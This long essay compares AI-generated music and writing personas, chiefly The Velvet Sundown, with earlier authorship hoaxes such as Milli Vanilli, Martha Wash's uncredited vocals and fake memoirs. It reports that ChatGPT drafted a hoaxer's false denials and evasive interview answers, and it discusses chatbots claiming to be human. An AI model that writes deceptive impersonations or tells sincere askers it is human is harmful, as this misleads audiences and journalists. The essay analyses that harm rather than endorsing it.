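# What past authorship hoaxes show about the harms of AI posing as human creators

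## What it means for an AI to pose as a human creator

An AI persona is an AI-generated public identity that represents no real person. It has a name and often a face, a voice or a life story. Some are openly presented as AI. Others are presented as the creators of songs, books or articles that an audience takes for human work. These belong to a long history of authorship hoaxes, in which someone gives a false account of who made a work and intends people to believe it, at least for a time. Invented poets, fake memoirists and singers who mimed to other people's voices all came before generative AI, the software that produces text, images or music on request. How much the old cases can teach about the new ones depends on what the audience gets wrong. A rock band that appeared on Spotify in the summer of 2025 is a useful first example because its audience could get nearly everything wrong.

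### The Velvet Sundown

The band The Velvet Sundown released its first album on 5 June 2025 and its second on 20 June, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025). Its Spotify biography introduced four members: Gabe Farrow, a singer and "mellotron sorcerer"; Lennie West, a guitarist; Milo Rains, who played bass and synthesizer; and Orion "Rio" Del Mar, a percussionist. The biography also described live shows and quoted praise attributed to the trade magazine Billboard. MusicRadar's *There's not a shred of evidence on the internet* considers the quotation bogus and reports that Google searches turned up none of the four men. It also reports that the songs appeared on more than 30 popular playlists run by anonymous accounts, and in Discover Weekly, the playlist that Spotify's software compiles for each user. By late June the band had almost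 350,000 monthly listeners.

Some of those listeners looked for the band, found nothing, and said so on Reddit. The streaming service Deezer, which runs an AI detector (software that estimates whether AI generated a recording), put a notice on the second album that some tracks might be AI-made. Then, on 29 June, an X account in the band's name attacked "so-called journalists" for spreading what it called a baseless theory. It insisted that the music was made with real instruments during long nights in a California bungalow, and that every chord and every mistake was human.

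These denials came from an outsider who called himself Andrew Frelon, but several news outlets reported them as the band's own, and *The Velvet Sundown explained* (Mouriquand, 2025) still did so after the affair was over. Canada's CBC News later identified Frelon as Tim Boucher, a specialist in web platform safety from Quebec, according to *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* (Tobitt, 2025) in the trade publication Press Gazette. According to his own account, which Webworm's *Rolling Stone Gets Hoaxed About a Hoax* reprinted in full, he renamed an old X account, copied the band's promotional pictures onto it, and asked ChatGPT for an angry thread about journalists who had never contacted "us". He then tagged those journalists one at a time. When they wrote to him, he asked for their deadlines and sent his answers about an hour before, so that they had little time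 to check. ChatGPT drafted most of the answers, and he edited them to sound more human.

Checking Boucher's X account would not have taken long. The band's Spotify page soon linked to a different one, which the band's makers had opened in June, while Boucher's dated from March. Bullshit Hunting's *A Free OSINT Lesson* treats the mismatch as an obvious warning. The music site Stereogum had instead concluded that Boucher's account was probably genuine because it was older than the fuss.

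On 2 July Boucher gave two telephone interviews. The Washington Post's reporter pressed him about the two accounts and did not seem convinced. Rolling Stone published its interview, in which he called the band an "art hoax" and admitted that it used Suno, a program that generates songs from written prompts. The admission was very likely true, although Boucher did not really speak for the band. He retracted it the next day, and the real makers disowned him. MusicRadar's *This is exactly what artists have been worried about* reports an email in which people who appear to have been those makers said that they "embrace ambiguity" and asked reporters to rely on verifiable sources. The band's official biography changed on 5 July according to The Fader, or on 3 July according to *The Velvet Sundown*, a page from Berklee, the American music college. The new version described a "synthetic music project"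 under human creative direction. AFP's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band admits* (2025) quoted its statement that AI tools had helped to generate all the "characters, stories, music, voices and lyrics".

Despite the quarrel, MusicRadar saw the band's monthly listeners rise from 300,000 to 850,000 in a week. It estimated that the ten most popular songs had earned at least $6,000 in royalties. By the time of the AFP report, the band had more than a million monthly listeners. How many of these were people is uncertain, since Spotify has a known problem with fake streams, and Boucher said he had bought automated plays for his own AI band the year before. No one has identified the band's real creator. After unmasking the impostor, CBC wrote that the creator "remains a mystery".

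### What the audience had wrong

A listener who took the June biography at face value believed that Farrow and his bandmates had made the songs, that they had done so by playing and singing, and that the four men existed. All three beliefs were false. They concern the maker, the method and the existence of the person presented, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

Ghostwriting misleads readers only about the maker. The celebrity on the cover exists and a human wrote the sentences, but it was a different human. Milli Vanilli, the pop duo who mimed to other singers' voices, are a similar case in music. Listeners can also be misled only about the method. Ben Camp, who teaches songwriting at Berklee, describes musicians who hum a riff, have an AI system generate a full arrangement around it, and then add a few instruments on top. If one of them releases the result under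 their own name without disclosing this, a fan who pictures a studio full of players is wrong about how the song was made but right about whose it is. A false belief about existence alone is harder to find in practice. An example would be a songwriter who truthfully credits herself and her session musicians but puts a generated frontman on the sleeve, whom fans take for a real man miming.

People can also mistake human creators for AI. A writer for The Atlantic, looking at artists whom Spotify associated with The Velvet Sundown, wondered in print whether the South Carolina singer Johnny Delaware might be fake. Boucher's *A tragic end has taken the real human band the Velvet Sundown*, published on his own website, reports that Delaware is real and was displeased. In a milder case, many X users decided that Boucher's account was a bot because he "liked" every mention of the band.

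Correcting one of these beliefs does not correct the rest. The revised biography disclosed how the songs came about and that the four men were characters, but not who was behind them. PRS for Music, the British society that collects songwriters' royalties, pointed out that the extent of AI's role was also still undisclosed.

An audience can come to believe falsely that a creator is human in several ways, which are not equally blameworthy. Concealment, meaning whatever keeps an audience from learning that a creator is not human, can be simple silence. NPR observed, in a report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH, that a Velvet Sundown song in Discover Weekly came with no warning that its voice belonged to no one. Misleading signs go further. The four names, the live shows and the Billboard quotation were meant to suggest a band, though none of them stated that the music was human. Outright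 denial means answering falsely when asked whether the creator is human.

On this scale, the makers of The Velvet Sundown relied heavily on misleading signs, while the flat denials that made them notorious came from Boucher. But their own statement disowning him could also mislead. It called the unauthorised interviews neither legitimate nor accurate, and in the best known of those interviews he had said that the band used Suno. Blunt's *The Velvet Sundown’s “Spokesperson” Is As Fake As The AI ‘Band’* interpreted the statement as disputing the use of AI, and a casual reader could easily have done the same. Before the admission, their X profile did carry the line "Not quite human. Not quite machine", which was a hint for anyone who found it.

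ChatGPT wrote the denial claiming that every chord was human, but the liar was the person who ordered it, posted it and knew it was false. When a chatbot tells someone who sincerely asks that it is human, no person has written or approved that sentence, so responsibility has to be traced to whoever built the system, or gave it a human character to play and released it. A system that someone sets up and then mostly leaves alone falls between these cases. Boucher later claimed to have run one, an automated freelance journalist that found topics and pitched stories to editors "mostly without intervention". He tagged that post as satire and fiction, so it is not evidence that the system worked, but such an arrangement is easy to imagine.

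### Pen names, ghostwriters and cartoon bands

Defenders of AI personas often point to accepted practices such as the use of pen names. After Press Gazette exposed the freelance journalist Margaux Blanchard as fake, someone using that name first denied using AI and then argued that freelancers "often use pen names". When asked about the anonymous background music on its playlists, Spotify told NPR that it does not dictate whether artists use real names, band names or pseudonyms.

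A pen name hides the name of a real person, who did the writing and can usually answer for it. An invented author is a creator who does not exist but is presented as real. Invented authors are much older than AI. In 1943 two Australian writers produced the complete works of a nonexistent modernist poet, Ern Malley, in a day. A pen name turns into an invented author as it acquires a made-up life. Tobitt reports that Steve Dinneen, editor of City AM Magazine in London, received a pitch about the city's fried chicken shops from a US-based writer called Joseph Wales. Wales was Wilson Kaharua, a man in Nairobi who generated his pitches with the chatbot DeepSeek, rented an American phone number for $3.99 a month and had bought a fake driving licence. A false name alone would not have harmed any editor, but the background that came with it misled Dinneen, and at least one of the restaurants in the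 pitch did not exist. Kaharua told him that he was not a scammer and was doing what he had to do to survive.

Ghostwriting is nearly the reverse of a pen name, since the name on the cover is a real person's but someone else wrote the book. Readers half expect it in memoirs by politicians and footballers, which is one reason it rarely causes a scandal.

Some acts have fictional members, and their audiences know it. Gorillaz, who emerged in 2001, are four cartoon characters who have appeared in videos and given interviews. Damon Albarn composed the music and Jamie Hewlett drew the band, as anyone can find out. Hatsune Miku, a character with a synthetic voice, performs as a hologram in stadiums full of people who sing along. Camp cites both, along with Daft Punk's helmets, and was surprised that people argued so much about The Velvet Sundown's identity and so little about its songs. The comparison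 is fair as far as it concerns hidden faces, but Gorillaz fans don't falsely believe that the band members are real. The July biography turned Gabe Farrow from an invented author into an openly fictional character without changing the music, though nobody could name a composer behind him as they can name Albarn.

People can also credit the machine itself. For *Advertising with AI* (2025), the literary scholar Tuuli Hongisto collected Amazon fiction listings that named ChatGPT as an author between December 2022 and February 2024 and studied 172 of them in detail. Descriptions used the AI credit as a selling point, inviting readers to find out whether an AI could write a book. As the novelty wore off, the share of new titles that advertised the credit fell. Only 41 of the 172 had received any rating. Hongisto suspects that most people who publish generated books now do not mention the AI. Crediting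 the AI could also mislead readers. Only 12 of the books listed ChatGPT as sole author, but most of the descriptions that discussed authorship called the book ChatGPT's work and left out the person who had prompted it, chosen the text and uploaded it.

Anthropic's paper of 2 December 2026 on the invariant subspace problem handled this better. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. In finitely many dimensions the answer is yes, because every such transformation has an eigenvector and maps the line through it into itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. The paper proves that in infinitely many dimensions the answer is no. It is signed by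 Anthropic's model Claude and also credits the humans, who read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Readers need not even trust the signature, because Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it successfully through three independent checking programs. A memoir can't be checked this way, so its readers rely much more on the name on the cover.

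### Carrying an old case over to a new one

Many practices resemble AI personas, so an old scandal's similarity to them proves little by itself. To sort good comparisons from poor ones, it helps to ask whether the false belief is the same, whether the same people lose out, and whether the same remedy would work.

Ghostwriting is a poor precedent for The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band. Readers of a ghostwritten book are wrong about who wrote it, while the band's listeners believed in a band that didn't exist. The ghostwriter has agreed to the arrangement and been paid, so if anyone is harmed it is the reader, and only slightly. The Velvet Sundown is more likely to harm musicians competing for the same listeners, who agreed to nothing. A publisher can also correct the deception by printing the ghostwriter's name on the cover, but The Velvet Sundown had no singer to credit.

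When older hoaxes were exposed, they usually turned out to have hidden human creators, such as the two poets who invented Ern Malley or the uncredited singers behind a miming duo. Somebody uploaded The Velvet Sundown's songs and presumably collects the money, but there is no hidden vocalist to credit. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights, would object that the hidden people are the musicians whose recordings trained the song generators. He told the BBC that the band was "theft dressed up as competition". If he is right, a great many musicians have been wronged, but no particular song can be traced to any one of them.

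AI has also made it easier to produce music under an invented artist's name. The Velvet Sundown put out three albums in under six weeks. Deezer told NPR in 2025 that it received nearly 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about a fifth of all uploads, much of it essentially spam. A maker can therefore risk failure, as happened with Boucher's own AI band, or try out several personas at once. Sienna Rose, a probably AI-generated singer who became popular on Spotify in early 2026, had appeared within a few months as a white redhead, a brunette and a Black R&B artist. The R&B version caught on, and the other two vanished from most services.

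Finally, software can now answer an audience on a persona's behalf. Earlier hoaxers had to write every letter themselves or find somebody willing to play the part in person, which was tiring, risky and sometimes unpleasant. Boucher admitted that he was much less comfortable lying on the telephone to one person acting in good faith than lying to crowds on X. Software does most of this work and may also remove the discomfort, though not reliably. ChatGPT wrote his denials on request, but Perplexity, another AI service, answered that impersonating a fake band to deceive people was not morally defensible, and he went ahead anyway.

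## Lip-syncing scandals and the people they cheated

Around 1990, two disputes over lip-syncing reached American courts, and the lawsuits left unusually good records of who had lost what. One concerned Milli Vanilli, who had not sung on their own album. The other concerned Martha Wash, who sang on hits by several dance groups while other women mouthed her words in the videos. People who argue about AI singers often cite these cases, although the hidden singers were human.

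### The rise and fall of Milli Vanilli

Frank Farian, the German producer behind the disco group Boney M., had often assembled groups whose public members mimed to vocals recorded by him or session musicians. In 1988 he was working on a version of "Girl You Know It's True", a song by the Baltimore group Numarx that German nightclubs had been playing. Around that time, Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, two dancers who hoped to become singers, visited his studio. Farian said in the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli Is Really a Marcel Marceau Act* (1990) that the recording was already finished and that he put it together with two people who wanted to perform. According to Stereogum's *30 Years Ago Milli Vanilli Won The Only Grammy*, he was still looking for lead vocalists when they arrived, and liked their looks better than their voices.

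The two men lived in a Munich housing project and had little money. Jay Cocks reported in Time, in *Fans, You Know It's True*, that Farian offered each of them $4,000 and later royalties to appear without singing. Morvan has also said, in an oral history of MTV quoted by Victor Li, that they signed a recording contract and took the advance before Farian told them they must lip-sync or pay everything back. The accounts differ on whether the pair knew what they were agreeing to.

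Charles Shaw, John Davis and Brad Howell sang on the album, with the sisters Jodie and Linda Rocco. Arista, which sold it in the United States, credited the vocals to "Rob and Fab". It listed Davis and Shaw as background vocalists and left Howell out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli’s Grammy Rescinded by Academy* (1990). The false credit also affected the Grammys, because the academy that awards them relied on record companies' credits and did not check them.

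Rumours began well before the admission. In December 1989 Shaw told a reporter from New York Newsday that he was one of three singers on the album and that the frontmen were impostors. Farian reportedly paid him $150,000 to retract the claim, 25 times what Shaw had reportedly earned for rapping on the title song. Trying to get anyone to believe him "was like running my head into a brick wall", Shaw said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Pact With the Devil’*. Audiences had already had a hint on 21 July 1989, when the hard drive that held the duo's vocals failed at an amusement park in Connecticut. According to Variety's *30 Years Ago, Milli Vanilli Returned Their Best New Artist Grammy*, the drive crashed at the start of the show, and the host had to coax the fleeing pair back on stage. In the popular version, one phrase of the song repeated over and over.

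Milli Vanilli still won the Grammy for best new artist in February 1990, after miming at the ceremony. Former Arista staff disagree about what the label knew by then. Ken Levy, who ran its creative services, told Variety that "we all knew" the duo had not sung on the album. Roy Lott, another executive, says that Farian denied it every time the label asked him.

The frontmen's demand to sing on the second album led to their exposure. Farian refused, and in mid-November 1990 he confirmed publicly that they had not sung on the first. On 19 November the academy revoked the award, something it had never done in 33 years. At a press conference the next day, reporters goaded the pair into singing a few lines to prove that they could. The academy's president, Michael Greene, said that it accepted "packaging" as part of the music business but could not accept a false credit. He also rejected the duo's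 suggestion that the Grammy go to the real singers.

### Refunds of up to three dollars

Fans filed more than 20 lawsuits. In *Freedman v. Arista Records, Inc* (1991), Judge James Giles in Philadelphia refused to let some seven million buyers sue as a single class. To win a fraud case, plaintiffs must show that they relied on the false statement. Arista had found buyers who heard the songs on the radio and wanted the album without knowing anything about the singers. It also pointed out that the frontmen's names were not on the outer cover. Giles reasoned that people respond to art for personal reasons, so no court could decide for all the buyers at once whether they had relied on the false statement. He did not decide whether Arista had defrauded anyone.

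Buyers did better in Chicago, where Judge Thomas O'Brien gave preliminary approval to cash payments in August 1991. Earlier that month he had rejected an offer from Arista and its parent company, Bertelsmann Music Group (BMG), of money off future Arista records. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Approves Milli Vanilli Settlement* lists refunds of $1 for a single, $2 for an album or cassette and $3 for a compact disc, with proof of purchase. Concertgoers could reclaim 5 per cent of the ticket price, up to $2.50. People who had bought merchandise got no money, but could add their names to a $250,000 donation that the companies had promised to charity.

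Marketing experts hired by BMG expected 5 to 15 per cent of an estimated ten million fans to claim, which would have been at least half a million people. Songfacts' *Milli Vanilli*, a page on a pop trivia site, puts the number of claims at about 80,000. The site is a weak source, but even several times that number would be fewer than the experts expected. At $3 each, 80,000 claims would have cost the companies $240,000, slightly less than their gift to charity. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1991) column reported that the companies also paid Yolo County, California, $100,000 to settle charges of false advertising.

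### Martha Wash's voice

Martha Wash was well known in dance clubs as half of the Weather Girls, who recorded "It's Raining Men". *Martha Wash* (Newman, 2014), a Rolling Stone profile, describes how producers used her voice under three other names. David Cole and Robert Clivillés put it on a song by Seduction, then recruited three attractive women to be the group and credited Wash as a backing vocalist. The Italian producers of Black Box paid her a flat fee for what she understood to be demos to show other singers how the songs should go. They used her vocals on nearly every track of their album without crediting her, and a French model, Katrin Quinol, lip-synced to them.

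Cole and Clivillés then did much the same under the name C+C Music Factory. Wash sang the hook of "Gonna Make You Sweat (Everybody Dance Now)", again believing it was a demo. According to court papers, she earned less than $1,000 and no royalties. The group's other singer, 19-year-old Zelma Davis, mimed the part in the video. In 1991 that song and a Black Box song that Wash had also sung were in the top five of Billboard's dance chart together.

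Wash believed that producers hid her because of her weight. Clivillés calls that ridiculous and says that he and Cole invited her to join the group several times. Wash admits she declined Cole's offer to join his production company. But the C+C rapper Freedom Williams said on television at the time that he would "rather look at Zelma onstage", which makes Clivillés' denial hard to accept in full.

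She sued over all three groups in the second half of 1990, and all three record labels settled for undisclosed sums. RCA, which distributed Black Box, also gave her an eight-album contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martha Wash Gets Her Form Back* (1990). Sony, the label behind C+C Music Factory, asked MTV to add a notice to the video crediting Wash with the vocals and Davis with the "visualization". Her suit against the producers, Cole and Clivillés, was still unresolved in June 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992). Two years later she recorded with them again and toured with the group.

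The settlements probably changed crediting practice by making labels afraid to leave singers out, though no one seems to have measured the effect. American copyright law contains no general duty to name the singer on a record. Newman writes that her lawsuits led to federal legislation making vocal credits compulsory on albums and in videos, but he names no statute, and later in the same article he attributes the change to suits by buyers of Milli Vanilli and Black Box records.

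### What each group lost

Record buyers had the weakest claim to a serious loss. BMG said it had received 49 complaints, seven of them about faulty discs, and the country's 17,000 main record shops reported about 100 requests for refunds. These figures, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli Lawsuits Denied* (1991), come partly from a defendant with a strong reason to understate complaints, but the low number of later claims supports them. Lionel Sobel, a law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rejects Offer to Settle 'Vanilligate' Suit* (1991), thought buyers had wanted a record with a certain sound and got it. Judah Labovitz, who represented the Philadelphia plaintiffs, replied in effect that the record came with a promise about who was singing, and that people are entitled to what they pay for. Labovitz was right about the promise, but few buyers seem to have cared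 enough to ask for their money back. His clients also argued that the Grammy had allowed Arista to charge more for the album. A higher price would have been a measurable loss, but the court ruled before anyone had to prove it.

Concertgoers had a better argument that they had been cheated, because they had paid to be in a room with the performers, but they had less evidence. Recorded vocals were already common on stage. Cocks lists Madonna, Janet Jackson and New Kids on the Block among the acts that used them, though they mimed to their own voices. Fans saw the dancing they had paid for but did not hear the men on stage sing, a loss that the settlement valued at $1 on a $20 ticket. The clearest sign that an audience minded comes from a Black Box show in New York, where Quinol mimed in a club that Wash had often played. Wash, who was there, said that regulars recognised her voice and some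 of them walked away from the stage. Time reported that two New Jersey assemblymen introduced a bill to make promoters tell fans about prerecorded singing.

The harm to uncredited singers is the best documented. Wash could show the recordings, the chart positions and the small flat fees, and three companies paid her rather than go to trial. Davis, Howell and Shaw lost public recognition for a Grammy-winning album, although it's less clear that recognition would have made them stars. Farian released their next album in 1991, which Billboard said met with "critical and commercial shrugs".

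The other nominees for best new artist were Neneh Cherry, Indigo Girls, Soul II Soul and Tone Loc. One of them would presumably have won, but nobody can say which. A Grammy brings no money, but the music business treats it as valuable publicity, and the runner-up never got that benefit because the academy left the category without a winner. In Michigan Public's *Milli Vanilli used to be Grammys poison… but not anymore* (2025), Stephen Thompson of NPR suggests that the harm spread further, because the embarrassment made Grammy voters warier of boy bands, K-pop groups and other acts whose credibility they doubted. This is plausible, but voters may have had other reasons to prefer acts like Steely Dan.

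Pilatus and Morvan took part in the deception and suffered more for it than anyone else. They told the Los Angeles Times in *Rob, Fab Get Their Lives in Sync* that their agent quit, their friends stopped calling, and both of them became depressed and abused drugs and alcohol. Their comeback album sold only about 2,000 copies. Pilatus died of an accidental overdose in a Frankfurt hotel in April 1998, aged 32, shortly after agreeing to work with Farian again. The scandal alone doesn't explain his death, since Morvan says both men were already getting loaded during their years of success, when they lived in fear of exposure. Morvan has kept working, and in November 2025 he received a Grammy nomination for narrating his memoir.

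Zelma Davis was in a similar position to the frontmen. When she said on the video set that the voice wasn't hers, label representatives told her to stop saying so. She told Newman that no label would work with her afterwards and that she blamed herself for 20 years.

### The producers

Farian did far better than the people he had hired. How much the album earned him is unclear, but by his own account he had paid the duo $2.1 million. The Philadelphia plaintiffs named him as a defendant, but the judge ended their class action before any court examined what he had done. Arista and BMG paid the refunds in Chicago and the settlement in Yolo County, and he had no Grammy to lose. Arista, which he claimed to have deceived, did not drop him. On the day he confessed, Lott said that he had "full support" and that the label would distribute his next album. He remained a successful producer and died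 in 2024.

Black Box's producers fared similarly. Their labels settled with the singers, and Daniele Davoli, one of the three producers, said in 2013 that the controversy had probably made the public more curious about the group. In both scandals the public turned against the lip-syncing performers it had seen, while the men who had made the decisions were mostly out of view.

### Would an AI singer cheat the same people?

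Milli Vanilli's fans were wrong about who was singing. A listener who takes an AI persona for a human singer makes the same mistake and is also wrong to think that a person is singing at all. Arista's legal argument also applies to AI music. People who first hear a song on an automated playlist often know as little about the performer as the radio listeners Arista identified, so many of them may not be relying on any belief about the singer. Listeners who look the singer up, like what they find and become fans have a stronger complaint.

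Most of the other victims of the lip-syncing scandals have no counterpart when the performer is an AI persona. An AI persona rarely sells concert tickets, and it can't be humiliated at a press conference or die in a hotel room, as human performers did. The rival nominees do have a counterpart in the human musicians who compete with AI personas for listeners and chart places. Some prizes avoid this competition by admitting only AI performers. Viply's *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026) announced a ceremony that November for virtual pop stars with record contracts and chart entries.

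The hardest question in the comparison is whether AI music has a counterpart to the uncredited singers. The faculty members Berklee interviewed about The Velvet Sundown stress different sides of it. Ben Camp sees AI as the newest tool in a long tradition of "ghost artists" and thinks it opens music to people who had been excluded because of a disability or because they lived in a small town. George Howard, who teaches music business, objects that companies often train their models on art without the artists' consent. He expects most creators to lose any chance of a sustainable career unless they enforce copyright.

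Someone who shares Ed Newton-Rex's view of AI music as theft can point to Wash's case. She recorded her voice for one purpose, and producers used it for another without telling her. Musicians whose albums trained a song generator could say much the same, and they didn't even get a small fee. But the performance on the Black Box records was recognisably Wash's, so a court could ask what it was worth, whereas a generated song can rarely be traced to one musician. Human singers also learn from other people's records. Wash grew up imitating the gospel singers Mahalia Jackson and Clara Ward, and nobody thinks she owed them royalties. However, software that produces songs on request can compete with every working singer at once, which Wash's imitation did not allow her to do.

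An earlier Black Box record falls between these positions. The producers of "Ride on Time" sampled a 1980 recording by Loleatta Holloway. She sued, and after a settlement they hired the British singer Heather Small to reproduce the same phrases and released the song again. Small's version contained none of Holloway's recording but still depended on Holloway's performance. An AI voice that imitates a known singer depends on that singer in much the same way, so the comparison with uncredited performers is strong. It is much weaker for an invented voice that resembles nobody in particular.

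Session musicians can also lose work to AI personas. Farian had to hire human singers and pay them something, whereas the maker of an AI persona may not need to hire anyone. We can't learn from the old scandals how much income musicians have lost this way.

Some of the old remedies also apply less well to AI personas. Platforms could copy Sony's notice on MTV, but there would be no singer to name. Refunds make little sense for a subscriber who has streamed a song a few times. An AI persona is also less likely to be exposed. Farian had to keep at least seven people quiet, but one talked to a newspaper and two others eventually demanded to sing on the second album, which a generated singer will never do.

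### Did the industry change its standards?

On 6 November 2025 the hip-hop producer Jermaine Dupri complained on X that the music industry had stripped Milli Vanilli of their Grammy but was now about to accept people who can't sing and make songs for "a fake person". He asked, "How is this any different than Milli Vanilli?" Hot 97's *Jermaine Dupri Warns AI Music Could Be The Next Milli Vanilli Moment* quotes the post, which followed a television interview about Xania Monet, the AI-generated singer created by Telisha "Nikki" Jones. Monet had just become the first AI artist to enter a Billboard radio chart, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘Auto-Tune Led Us Here’* (2025). Vice's *How Is This Any Different Than Milli Vanilli?* sided with Dupri and called the trend exploitation.

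The obvious difference is that Jones had gone on television to talk about it. Greene said he took back the Grammy because of the false credit, and he accepted that the industry packages its acts. By that standard, the industry can consistently accept an openly artificial singer, but not reward a band with four invented members. Dupri could fairly answer that the public in 1990 was laughing at two men who couldn't sing, not thinking about credits, and that reporters made the two men try. Openness doesn't settle the matter for fans today either. When the techno producer Charlotte de Witte worked with an AI singer in November 2026, the response was mixed, according to the headline of Euronews' *Charlotte de Witte's AI singer collaboration divides techno fans* (2026).

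The music historian Ted Gioia, in *How the Record Industry Ruthlessly Punished Milli Vanilli for Anticipating the Future*, also sees a double standard but would instead correct it by giving the Grammy back. He argues that lip-syncing, studio trickery and stars chosen for their looks have become ordinary. The academy never revoked Phil Spector's awards, even after his murder conviction, and Gioia suspects that the duo's real offence was making the voters look foolish. Morvan makes a similar case in NewsOne's *Milli Vanilli Member Says Auto-Tune Is No Different Than Lip Syncing*, saying that singers who use pitch-correction software are pretending too.

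Gioia is more convincing when he argues that the punishment was too severe than when he argues that there was little to punish. Auto-tune alters a singer's own voice, and two of his precedents, the cartoon band the Archies and the hologram Hatsune Miku, never passed for human beings. Milli Vanilli's record credited people who hadn't sung on it. But Gioia is right that the duo, who had the least power in the arrangement, were punished, while the careers of Farian and of Arista's president, Clive Davis, whom the duo accused of knowing about the deception, carried on as before.

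The academy has since ruled on AI voices. In 2023 an anonymous songwriter called Ghostwriter submitted "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI vocals that imitated Drake and the Weeknd. The academy's head, Harvey Mason Jr., accepted that a human had written the song but declared it ineligible, partly because neither the artists nor their label had cleared the vocals, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Digital Disharmony*. In 1990 the academy had acted because the credits were false, and it gave nothing to the men who had actually sung.

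## Fake memoirs, invented reporters and false testimony

Memoirs and news reports are forms of testimony, which people believe because of who gives it and what that person is supposed to have lived through or seen. A Milli Vanilli album sounded the same after the scandal, which may be one reason so few buyers asked for their money back. A memoir's words also stay the same when its author turns out to be a fake, but readers lose their reason for believing them.

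### Why readers need the author to exist

Readers of a prison novel don't need the novelist to have been in prison, and they can judge most of the book, including its research and dialogue, from the page. A prison memoir contains many things nobody else can confirm, such as what the author feared at night or what a guard said when the two were alone. Readers accept these things because the author was there. News reporters mostly describe other people's experiences, so readers trust them to have found and spoken to those people, and trust an editor to have checked.

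In October 1999 a Zurich lawyer filed a complaint about *Fragments*, a Holocaust memoir that a journalist had exposed as false. He said that he would never have bought it as a novel, and that its author had "maliciously tricked" him into feeling sympathy. That harm is harder to measure than the price of the book. Gross and Hoffman (2004) quote the complaint in *Memory, Authority, and Identity*, their study of the affair.

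False testimony does harm when people believe it and act on it by following advice, giving money or supporting a law. If nobody had the experience described, they acted for a reason that never existed, and they may not be able to undo the harm to themselves or others. *Go Ask Alice* (1971) may have done this on a large scale. It purported to be the diary of a 15-year-old girl who starts taking LSD and later dies, and it may have sold five million copies. Its copyright belonged to a therapist who said she had only edited a real diary, which the publisher kept locked away. According to Bunk's *Literary Hoaxes and the Ethics of Authorship*, the scholar Christopher Miller suggests that the book contributed to the American war on drugs, and so to a wave of imprisonments. This is hard to test because the war on drugs had many other causes.

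A fake may also do little harm, because readers may doubt the story, believe it and do nothing, or follow advice that turns out to be sound. To show that a fake did serious damage, a critic has to find people who relied on it and say what they lost.

### James Frey's readers

James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces* (2003), a memoir of addiction and recovery, sold nearly two million copies after Oprah Winfrey chose it for her television book club. In January 2006 the website the Smoking Gun reported that parts of it were untrue. Frey had really been in a clinic, but he admitted that he had falsified his time in jail and invented his role in a train accident that killed a schoolgirl. *Frey Says Falsehoods Improved His Tale* (Wyatt, 2006) quotes him as explaining that he wanted the stories to have "dramatic arcs".

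Readers sued, and the publisher, Random House, set aside $2.35 million to settle. It advertised the settlement in 962 newspapers, but only 1,729 people claimed refunds, which cost $27,348, or about $16 each, according to the Mail & Guardian's *About 1 700 readers ask for A Million Little Pieces refund* (2007). That is fewer than one buyer in a thousand. The lawyers received $783,000. Claiming was a nuisance, since owners of the hardback had to tear out page 163 and send it in, according to The A.V. Club's *James Frey costs publisher $2.35 million*. But many readers also seem not to have felt cheated. Weekly sales fell by more than half in the first weeks, yet the plaintiffs' lawyer said the book remained a bestseller for another 26 weeks. Many of the 20,000 messages on Winfrey's website criticised her for turning against it.

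The settlement dealt with the price of the book, which was the least that readers could have lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Website Finds Facts Behind Addiction Memoir Are Shaky* called Frey an inspirational figure for recovering addicts, and EBSCO's *A Million Little Pieces by James Frey* says the book resonated especially with readers who were struggling with similar problems. Frey wrote in a note for later editions that most of his inventions made him "tougher and more daring and more aggressive" than he was. For example, he had described having a root canal without anaesthetic, which staff at the clinic doubted. Addicts who compared their own recovery with Frey's were therefore comparing it with a fictional character's, and some may have concluded that they were weak. Nobody seems to have documented a relapse that the book caused, though refund claims would not have revealed one. The book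 may also have helped people, since Frey was right that addiction is very hard to beat.

### Binjamin Wilkomirski and the real survivors

*Fragments*, the book in the Zurich complaint, appeared in German in 1995 as the memoir of Binjamin Wilkomirski, a Swiss clarinettist. It describes a small Jewish boy who sees his father killed in Riga and survives two concentration camps. The book won prizes in Britain, France and the United States, and the American judges chose it over a book by Elie Wiesel, an Auschwitz survivor. Wilkomirski went on a speaking tour to help raise money for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. In August 1998 the Swiss journalist Daniel Ganzfried reported that the author was really Bruno Grosjean, a Christian who was born in Switzerland in 1941 to an unmarried mother and spent his early years in foster homes. Wilkomirski's literary agent commissioned the historian Stefan Maechler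 to investigate. The American publisher, Schocken, suspended the book in November 1999 because of Maechler's draft report, according to Publishers Weekly's *Schocken Books Cancels Fake Holocaust Memoir* (1999).

Many people had kept earlier doubts to themselves. Maliszewski's *A Holocaust Fantasy*, a review of two books on the affair, attributes this to the great deference critics show Holocaust memoirs. Such deference is reasonable when it spares real survivors an insulting interrogation, but it also protected Wilkomirski, who accused those who questioned him of trying to steal his life. Herman Rosenblat, a real survivor, invented a love story about a girl who threw apples to him over a camp fence. When the historian Deborah Lipstadt doubted it, a film producer similarly told her that she had sinned against the memory of the dead. In The Forward's *A Danger Greater Than Denial*, she wrote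 that Rosenblat and his promoters had created "yet another obstacle" for survivors trying to convince others that their stories are true.

Holocaust deniers do use these fakes. Misha Defonseca, who wrote another false memoir, confessed that she was not Jewish and had not lived with wolves during the war. JTA reported that the denier David Duke then featured the story on his website. The historian Deborah Dwork feared that young people who half remembered the scandal would be more willing to accept deniers' arguments. But Lipstadt, in *Holocaust Denial*, cites surveys in Europe and North America that consistently found deniers had persuaded very few people, so a general collapse of belief is unlikely.

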